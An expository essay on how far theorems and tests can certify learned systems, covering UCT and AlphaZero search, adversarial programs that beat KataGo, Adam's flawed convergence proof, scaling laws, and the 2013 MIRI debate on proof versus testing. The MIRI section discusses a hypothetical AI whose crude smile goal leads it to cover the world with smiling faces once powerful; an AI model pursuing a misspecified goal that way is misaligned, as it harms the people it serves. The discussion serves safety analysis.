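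Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule called UCT that treats this choice like a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. In its basic form, at a position with t visits, it picks the move with the largest

average result + √(2 ln t / s),

where s is how often the search has tried the move and results lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 110 visits one move has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and another 0.5 over 10. Their totals are 0.91 and 1.47, so the search tries the second move next.

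The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If s results are independent and have the same mean, their average exceeds that mean by c or more with probability at most e^(−2sc²). Substituting the bonus for c makes this bound t^(−4), so a move's true value is rarely higher than its average plus the bonus. But inside a tree the results drift, because the choices further down improve during the search. Kocsis and Szepesvári therefore allow a larger bonus and argue by induction on the depth of the tree.

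Their theorem concerns a decision problem with D steps, a fixed number of actions at each step, and rewards between 0 and 1. If UCT multiplies the bonus by D, then after n visits to the starting state, the expected error of its value estimate is of order (log n)/n. The probability of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero at least as fast as some negative power of n.

That power can be very small. In the bound behind the theorem, the exponent of n is −(ρ/2)(Δ/36)², where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions and ρ is a positive constant. If Δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1, halving the bound takes 2^259,200 times as many visits. Like Du and Wan's theorem about Shellsort, this theorem gives little information about the sizes that people work with.

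Kocsis and Szepesvári left out most of their proofs for lack of space. Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu argued in 2019 that the proof is incomplete, because results inside a tree may not settle around their mean as quickly as the proof assumes. They proved a similar theorem with a bonus based on powers of the visit counts instead of a logarithm. *POLY-HOOT* (2020) extends their approach to problems with a continuous range of actions.

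The theorem also applies to a single decision-maker facing chance, not to two opposing players. For games, Kocsis and Szepesvári relied on experiments with random artificial game trees. UCT needed roughly as many visits to find the correct move as alpha-beta needed leaves. For these experiments, they changed the rule so that the bonus shrinks faster further down the tree. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, whom Chess Programming Wiki quotes, wrote in 2010 that UCT did better than minimax methods in Go, while minimax still prevailed in chess.

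### The rule that AlphaZero and KataGo use

AlphaZero, from DeepMind, and KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, guide this search with a neural network that has two kinds of output. The *policy* gives each move a probability, and the *value* estimates the chance of winning. The training algorithm uses games the program plays against itself to adjust the policy to match the moves the search preferred, and the value to predict who won.

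AlphaZero's search picks the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability from the policy, N is the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. KataGo uses a variant of this rule. The factor c comes from empirical tuning. In the pseudocode that DeepMind published, it grows slowly with N according to two constants, 19,652 and 1.25, which no theorem supplies.

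The UCT theorem doesn't cover this rule. UCT's bonus treats all moves alike, so the search returns to each of them at a known minimum rate. Here the bonus is proportional to P, so the search may take a very long time to try a move to which the policy assigns a very low probability. If c is 1, P is 0.0001 and the leading move is ahead by 0.5, the search first tries the low-probability move after about 25 million visits.

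The value estimates are another departure. With unlimited visits, the tree would eventually reach the end of every line, and exact results would outweigh the network's estimates. In a real game, most of the averages consist of estimates. If those estimates are wrong in the same way for a whole class of positions, averaging more of them doesn't remove the error.

### Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

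In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory. They capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not access the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search as it improved.

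The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, so KataGo received no points for that territory under the scoring rules in use. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the outcome, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

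The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The same adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

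More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level Wang and colleagues consider far beyond the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it won 72 percent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 84 percent.

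KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They first attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions. One new adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, then relied on the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing.

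For the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Each new KataGo learned to beat the previous round's adversary, usually in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. The final adversary could still beat the final KataGo. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of that KataGo's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. The defence did make attacks harder, since the separate adversary won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

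The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which its developer had suggested might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness.

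The table gives results for adversaries that use the ring attack. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. Each adversary trained against the program in its row or a closely related one.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
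| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues thought that a lot more training of this kind might make KataGo take too much computation to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They suggest generating varied attacks faster, or training against a population of different opponents. They also point out that their attackers faced a frozen program, whereas a developer could keep updating a program in use.

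### Average strength and guaranteed strength

KataGo's training rewards good results in the positions that games against itself tend to reach. The large rings of stones that it misjudges seem to be rare in those positions, so even a serious misjudgement hardly affects its average result. Its opponents in training misjudge the rings too and have no reason to steer the game towards them. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs don't cover a finite training run with a neural network.

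In the Go experiments, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they put strength on a single scale. Fishtest could miss a similar weakness in Stockfish if the old and new versions shared it, since neither would be likely to exploit it.

Full minimax would have ruled this out, because its guarantee holds against every opponent, not just on average over some of them. With a rule against repeating positions, every game of Go ends. White's compensation for moving second usually includes a half point, which prevents draws, so one colour has a forced win. A full minimax player would win every game with that colour. With the other colour, it would lose only to an opponent who never made a move that gave up the forced win. If the players alternated colours, no opponent could therefore win more than half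 the games, however it had trained.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can run that player. Experiments with adversaries can't replace it either. A successful adversary gives a lower bound on the program's worst-case loss rate, but a failed search for one gives no upper bound, because a better attack may exist.

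## Training deep networks: methods that worked before they were explained

Researchers developed the algorithms that trained the networks in KataGo and Stockfish mostly by empirical tuning. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Ben Recht received a prize for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In a speech there, Rahimi said that the whole field had become alchemy and complained that people relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood.

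Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge that machine learning had become alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought the charge was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they already worked, because training was not guaranteed to converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

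Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he respected alchemical work and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people with good intuitions pass those intuitions on to newcomers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht added that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments. Benchmark scores show only that a method works, so they wanted controlled experiments, like those in physics, to explain why. LeCun's historical examples don't really answer this request, because researchers can run such experiments as soon as a method exists, without waiting for a theory.

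### Batch normalization and its first explanation

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, which most deep networks used by then. Training usually goes through the examples in small random groups called batches. For each unit, batch normalization takes the unit's values across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies each result by a number γ and adds a number β. Training adjusts both numbers, so the network can undo the normalization if that works better. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of the batch's mean and standard deviation, so its output for one example no longer depends on the others in the batch.

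Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported in *Batch Normalization* that the method let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. They argued that each layer must keep adapting during training because the distribution of its inputs shifts as the parameters of earlier layers change. They called this *internal covariate shift* and proposed that fixing the mean and variance of the inputs would reduce it.

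In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this with the kind of simple experiment Rahimi had asked for. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, so the later layers' inputs kept shifting. If such shifts were what slowed training, the noisy network should have trained badly. Instead it trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the plain one, although its layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

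Because the mean and variance may be the wrong way to measure the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. A 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions had almost no shift when trained without batch normalization. The normalized version trained much better, even though its gradients before and after the earlier layers' update were almost unrelated.

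Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, change more smoothly as the parameters change. The gradient then remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. They support this with measurements and with a theorem about a single unit and a batch of m examples. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's m outputs in the plain network, and ĝ the same gradient in the normalized network. Let ŷ be the normalized outputs and σ the standard deviation of the outputs before normalization. Then

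‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (sum of g)²/m − (g · ŷ)²/m).

The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would raise or lower all m outputs together, and the second is the part that would move them further apart or closer together. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so neither affects the loss.

The theorem is much narrower than the explanation. If γ is much larger than σ, the bound allows a steeper gradient than without batch normalization, though Santurkar and colleagues found that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorem also compares two networks with the same parameters at one moment, so it doesn't prove that a whole training run will be faster. Santurkar and colleagues also found that other normalization methods worked about as well, even though some made the layers' inputs less stable than in a plain network. They concluded that the benefit of batch normalization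 "might be somewhat serendipitous".

As with TimSort, the method worked but people's explanation for it was wrong. The mistake did little harm here because engineers chose the method for its results. But anyone who used the explanation to predict how noise would affect a normalized network would have been wrong.

### Adam and the error in its proof

Adam is a popular version of gradient descent that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced together with a proof that it converges. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, put the number of citations of that paper at nearly 250,000. For each parameter x, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

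m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here α_t is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v_t means that a parameter with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the usual version divides m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. One of the failures Rahimi described in his speech turned out to be a software bug in which a change in rounding had turned β₂ from 0.999 into 1, so v_t stayed at zero.

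The proof concerns a loss function f_t that can change at every step, as it does when each step uses a different batch. An algorithm's *regret* after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single value of x, chosen in hindsight:

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x).

Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret, R_T/T, goes to zero if the loss functions are convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

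Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found the error in Adam's convergence proof. The proof assumes that the factor α_t/√v_t, by which Adam multiplies the averaged gradient, never increases. This holds for plain gradient descent with shrinking steps, where the corresponding factor is α_t. But Adam's v_t is an average that gives older gradients less and less weight, so it can fall after a large gradient, and the factor can then increase.

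Reddi and colleagues' counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1, and the losses Cx, −x, −x repeat forever, with C greater than 2. Every three steps, the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 if C is 3. The table shows how x moves over three steps after v_t has settled into a repeating pattern, assuming that α is constant and ignoring the limits at −1 and 1.

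| Loss | Slope | v | Adam's move | Plain gradient descent's move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3x | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05α | −3α |
| −x | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76α | +α |
| −x | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97α | +α |
| Total | | | +0.68α | −α |

Adam divides the large slope by almost 3 and the small ones by little more than 1, so the two steps in the wrong direction outweigh the one in the right direction. Plain gradient descent goes to −1, while Adam goes to 1, the worst possible point. Adam's average regret never falls below 2/3.

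Although β₂ isn't set to 0.1 in practice, Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret doesn't go to zero. In one experiment with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. Their repaired version, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far, which keeps the factor from growing. Its average regret provably goes to zero on convex problems.

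In July 2026 Heilman and Mohanty removed the condition on β₁ and β₂ by showing that, for any fixed settings, Adam fails on the repeating slopes c, −1, −1 if c is only slightly larger than 2. Several related algorithms, including AdamW and Muon, fail on the same example.

### Why people kept using Adam

These results changed practice very little. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with Adam or AdamW at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, settings that Reddi and colleagues' theorem covers. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

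One reason is probably that the theorems fix Adam's settings first and then construct a problem on which those settings fail, whereas an engineer starts with the problem and tunes the settings for it. According to Heilman and Mohanty, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) shows that when the problem is fixed first, some settings make Adam converge.

The damage can also be tiny. According to Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, their example works only if c is between 2 and about 2.00005 at the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999. The average regret is then less than 0.00004 per step, too little to notice in a real training run. Examples with rare, very large gradients cause more damage, and Reddi and colleagues think such gradients could at least slow down real training.

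AMSGrad's convergence guarantee doesn't help much with deep networks, because it assumes a convex loss and theirs isn't convex. Neither AMSGrad nor Adam therefore has a guarantee for such networks. Reddi and colleagues got similar or better results with AMSGrad on a few small tasks, but Adam had far more experimental evidence behind it.

Rahimi and Recht pointed out a further obstacle in their addendum. People adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so successful designs are those that suit these algorithms. A faster algorithm may therefore produce worse results on new data, which makes it hard for theorists to improve one part of the process on its own.

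### Carrying settings over to larger networks

In a few areas, engineers can now use theory to work out what to do before they try it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples, the most practical of which concerns the step size, or learning rate. Engineers can easily test many step sizes on a small network, but doing so on a large one takes a great deal of compute. The best value for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, because the best step size depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer.

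Suppose a unit has n inputs, each close to 1 or −1. Adam moves every weight by roughly the step size, in the direction that reduces the loss. If the loss falls when the unit's weighted sum rises, Adam raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers those on negative inputs, so all n changes increase the sum. With a step size of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 1 if there are 1,000 inputs, and by about 10 if there are 10,000. To keep the effect the same, the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The random starting weights only have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, because their contributions partly cancel and the sum would grow only with √n if their size were fixed.

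Greg Yang and Edward Hu published the general theory in 2021. It expresses each setting as a constant times a power of the width n, such as η = η₀ · n^c, and identifies which exponents still give sensible training as n goes to infinity. Apart from exponents that make the network diverge or learn nothing, there are only two kinds of outcome. In one, the inner layers hardly change their response to any given example, and the network learns by recombining the random features it started with. In the other, the inner layers learn new features. *Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, is the set of exponents that gives the second outcome.

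Engineers can then tune η₀ on a small network and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers of various widths trained on Wikipedia text. With the usual scaling, the best step size fell as the networks got wider, but with μP it stayed nearly constant.

The theory doesn't give a value for η₀, so somebody still has to find it by trial. It also describes the limit of infinite width, and doesn't by itself show how wide a network must be before the best settings stop changing. Simon and colleagues cite recent work, some of it from 2025, which suggests that the best settings settle quickly as width grows because a few statistics of the network do. For now, engineers rely on experience that the transfer works at the widths they use.

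### Scaling laws and other measured regularities

The *loss* of a large network on new data is surprisingly predictable. Within a family of similar networks, it falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. If X is one of these and the others are not the bottleneck, the loss is roughly

L = a · X^(−k),

where a and k come from measurements. If k were 0.1, ten times as much computation would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, and another factor of ten would do the same again. Companies use such *scaling laws* to decide how to divide their computing budget.

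Nobody has derived a scaling law from a description of the network and its data, so it is not a theorem. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them based on patterns in the data, and can derive power laws in simplified models. But according to Simon and colleagues, no theory reliably predicts k in realistic cases, though work from 2026 has made some progress. A forecast for a network ten times larger than any before it therefore extrapolates beyond the measurements. Some formulas for Shellsort's average speed failed when they were extrapolated to long enough lists.

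Another regularity relates the step size to the curvature of the loss. In the model with one parameter from the first section, the error was (2w − 6)² and gradient descent converged for any positive step size below 0.25. The limit for any such curve is 2 divided by its second derivative, which is 8 in this case. A deep network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these is its *sharpness*. When researchers train a network on all examples at once with step size η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, the limit for stability in the simple theory, and then stays near that value.

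Researchers noticed this before they could explain it, but the explanation has advanced quickly. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the parameters start to swing back and forth, and the swings push the network towards regions of lower sharpness. In 2025 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described the average path of training as a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature, and their predictions closely matched real training runs. It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place, and proofs exist only for simplified networks. The full explanation also doesn't yet extend to Adam with small batches.

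### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and his 13 co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a real theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They cite five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that can be solved mathematically, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, laws found by measurement, theory about hyperparameters, and patterns that very different networks share.

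*Deep linear networks*, which leave out the ReLUs, are the best-known solvable case. Suppose the data contain a pattern of strength s, and the network represents it by the product of two weights that start out equal and tiny. The product p then grows according to

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

At first p grows exponentially at rate 2s, then levels off at s. If p starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength s = 4 is half learned at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. The network therefore learns patterns one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

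LeCun might say that studying deep linear networks is looking for keys under the street light, since nobody builds useful products from them. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, defends the practice. If the aim is understanding, it makes sense to start with the cases that are easiest to analyze and extend the theory from there. But these cases can also mislead. Early theories of infinitely wide networks used a scaling in which the inner layers barely change during training, which made the mathematics tractable but left out how networks learn features.

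Learning mechanics would resemble the physics of gases, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues want it to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They also want it to be simple, useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops working. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to strict worst-case bounds. This preference differs from the tradition behind Adam's convergence proof and from classical learning theory's bounds on a network's error on new data.

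Simon and colleagues also answer the common objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are easy, and that major sciences took decades too. This is reasonable, but it shows only that past failure doesn't rule out success. Another objection is that solvable models are far too primitive to explain a large language model. They accept that explaining one will take a long time, but point out that partial theories such as μP already help with large models. This is their strongest reply, because engineers can check it.

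Another objection is that we need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think we need both. The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people to remain involved during a transition, and think that human oversight needs a theory people can understand. Language models can already find new proofs that people then check, as with Du and Wan's theorem. In learning mechanics, checking a derivation wouldn't be enough, because its approximations also have to match measurements.

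The programme has large gaps. It relies heavily on the idea that a finite network roughly approximates an infinite one, which Simon and colleagues admit nobody has stated precisely or proved. They also list as an open question why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent. Heilman and Mohanty's result doesn't settle this, since it describes a case in which both fail.

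The evidence that different networks share patterns has also become less certain. Several studies had found that networks with different designs, even text and image networks, represent their inputs more similarly as they improve. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If so, a theory developed for one network may apply to others less easily than Simon and colleagues hope.

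### What the theory could say about one trained network

A finished learning mechanics could predict how strong a Go program like KataGo becomes with a given amount of training, and might also predict which positions such programs learn badly. Deep linear networks learn weak patterns last, so testers with such a theory might have known to check rarely seen positions, like the large rings of stones that KataGo misjudged. But whether a particular copy of KataGo misjudges a given ring depends on its parameters, which depend partly on the random numbers used in training.

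Even with a perfect theory of training, researchers could not use it to detect a harmful pattern in the data. They could predict what the pneumonia model learns about asthma, but not that using the model could endanger patients.

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to help with safety mainly by supporting *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers in that field often assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A theory could predict when training produces such directions, so an inspector would know when to trust a tool that looks for them. The inspector would still have to apply the tool to the particular network. A guarantee about that network requires a proof that uses its parameters, and even an estimate of how often it fails requires testing it or doing calculations on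 its weights.

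## Proof or testing: the 2013 dispute between MIRI and its critics

On 27 October 2013 five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy, and much of the conversation was about how anyone could become confident that a very capable AI system is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, worked for MIRI. Their critics were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there; and Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and a 62-page transcript. The editors paraphrased parts of the transcript, so the wording isn't always the speakers' own.

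Everyone agreed that a general AI's behaviour is much harder to predict than a Mars rover's. According to Amodei, they disagreed about whether this complexity calls for more effort at formal proof or for a move to statistical terms. He took Yudkowsky to favour proof and Steinhardt to favour statistics. Yudkowsky accepted this description only with reservations, because he wanted to prove much less than it suggests.

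### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

Yudkowsky wanted theorems about an AI's reasoning, not a theorem that it will do good in the world. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), he says that first-order logic, the standard formal language for proofs, suits transistors but is a bad fit for the outside world, which a system has to handle with probabilities. A theorem about reasoning might show, for example, that the system updates its probabilities roughly as probability theory requires and will keep doing so after it rewrites its own code.

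Yudkowsky worried about rewriting because the errors accumulate. If each rewrite independently has a 0.1 percent chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals have about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of surviving 1,000 rewrites and less than a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. To keep the total risk under 1 percent over 10,000 rewrites, the risk of each would have to be about one in a million. A proof that covers all rewrites at once avoids this accumulation. He doubted that a complete proof was possible and hoped for a weaker result that would at least stop each rewrite from adding a separate chance of error.

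He was willing to leave other parts of a system unproved. If one part proposes proofs and another checks them, it hardly matters how the first part finds them. He also accepted a vision module with learned parameters, since it would inform decisions without making them. He was more nervous about a part that chooses actions because they worked in the last thousand simulations, especially if those actions include changing the system's own code. In 2012 he had written that a proof of stable self-modification would not guarantee safety, but that having no proofs at all would guarantee disaster.

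Three weeks before the meeting, MIRI had published a warning about proofs, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). It starts from an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin proved secure in 1979, on the assumption that nobody can factor a certain large number n. The scheme squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by n. With n = 77, the messages 2 and 9 both become 4, because 81 is 77 + 4. Anyone who finds such a pair can use the difference to factor n. Here the difference is 7, which is a factor of 77. A method for undoing the encryption could therefore also be used to factor n.

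But the same reasoning shows how an attacker could factor 77 by getting the owner's machine to decrypt a chosen message. The attacker squares 9 modulo 77, submits the result, 4, and can find a factor if the machine returns 2. Rabin's theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can use the decryption machine.

### Why a clean test record might mislead

Yudkowsky's main argument against relying on tests rested on what he called context change, a form of distribution shift. When a system that did well in 10,000 simulations acts in the real world, it faces a case from a different distribution. A superintelligent system would also have options that no weaker version had.

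He gave the example of a system whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only do this by making people happy, and its programmers see 10,000 good results. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them and nobody is happy.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. To make people smile by making them happy, the system would need a detailed understanding of people, and they thought it strange that such a system would have so crude a goal. Steinhardt added that because the world changes all the time, a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it reached human level, so one that does reach it should already be robust. His model was the human brain, in which hardly any decision depends on a single part.

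Yudkowsky replied that the system in his example understands the world correctly, and that the programmers have misunderstood the system. The healthy parts of a system can notice and correct false beliefs because these lead to failed predictions, but a wrong goal doesn't, so the system has no reason to correct it. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous systems would get the world wrong first and so never become a threat, which would make safety and competence go together. Yudkowsky thought that a system has to work in order to be safe, but that it could also work without being safe.

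The Go program KataGo became superhuman without becoming robust, since it loses to opponents who exploit its misjudgement of large rings of stones. This counts against Steinhardt's argument. The misjudgement was also a false belief about the board, which training didn't correct because the situation rarely came up. Yudkowsky's claim that systems correct their false beliefs therefore holds only for beliefs they get to test.

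Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a probe to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt pointed out that little can go wrong in space, and said that the extra work needed for AI shouldn't rely entirely on formal proof. Muehlhauser replied that even the Mars rover doesn't rely entirely on proof, and Steinhardt agreed. None of the participants wanted proof without tests, but they disagreed about how far test results carry over to new situations.

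### What 1,000 clean trials show

Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees to hold exactly as stated. If 1,000 trials went well, and the trials were truly independent and alike, he would trust that the next one had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

Laplace's rule of succession gives almost exactly this figure. It assumes that every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. A system with failure rate p passes n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the probability density of p is therefore (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the mean of p is 1/(n + 2), or 1/1,002 for 1,000 trials.

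This average isn't an upper limit. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 trials. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 for the failure rate p gives a statistical guarantee, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no more than about 3 in 1,000. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

Bounding the rate at one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean trials, or almost six years of continuous testing at one minute per trial. If one trial fails, the number required rises to about 4.7 million. Yudkowsky thought anyone who could get a complex system to a 90 percent guarantee could probably push it to 99.99999 percent with a bit more effort. By testing alone, a 90 percent guarantee takes 29 clean trials and a 99.99999 percent guarantee takes about 30 million. His remark makes sense only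 if the confidence comes from understanding the system, and he said he didn't believe testing could reach even 90 percent for a superintelligence.

Clean trials are less reassuring if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Under Laplace's assumptions, the probability that m further uses all go well after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of a million more uses without any failure is 0.1 percent.

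These calculations hold only if later use resembles the trials. Suppose 1 percent of later uses involve a situation that never came up in testing, and the system fails in half of those. It then fails in at least 1 of every 200 uses on average, however many millions of trials it has passed.

Statisticians can weaken the assumption. If no situation is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing, then the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. With w = 10, bounding the failure rate in use at one in a million takes about 30 million trials without a failure. This supports Steinhardt's view, recorded in MIRI's summary, that statistical methods need not rely on strong assumptions, since the bound requires only a limit on how much more common any situation can become. But no value of w is large enough if a situation can occur in use but never in testing, and Yudkowsky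 was worried about such situations.

### Generalisation bounds

The 3/n rule applies only to fresh trials. A training algorithm chooses a network because it does well on the training examples, so a perfect score on those examples is much weaker evidence of a low error rate than a perfect score on new ones. *Generalisation bounds* take this choice into account and give an upper limit on the network's error on new examples.

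Suppose a training algorithm chooses among N functions using m independent examples. A function with an error rate above ε gets all the examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that any of the N functions is this bad and still gets a perfect score is then at most N · e^(−εm). If we allow a probability δ of being misled, every function with a perfect score has an error rate of at most

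(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a single function and δ = 0.05, the bound is the earlier 3/m. The term ln N loosens the bound to account for choosing the function after seeing the examples.

A deep network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each can be any of 2^52,800,000 functions, so ln N is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the formula limits the error rate to about 730, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Classical learning theory's more refined measures of how many patterns a network can fit also gave useless limits for large networks.

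Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 why such refinements couldn't help. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes with random ones, then trained a network of about that size until it got every training label right. Nothing can do better than guess on new pictures with random labels, so the error rate was 90 percent. When trained on the real labels, a network of the same design classified 86 to 89 percent of new pictures correctly, depending on which common precautions against memorising were in use. A bound based only on the design, the number of examples and the training error is the same in both cases, so it has to allow for 90 percent errors even with real labels and can't explain the network's success with them.

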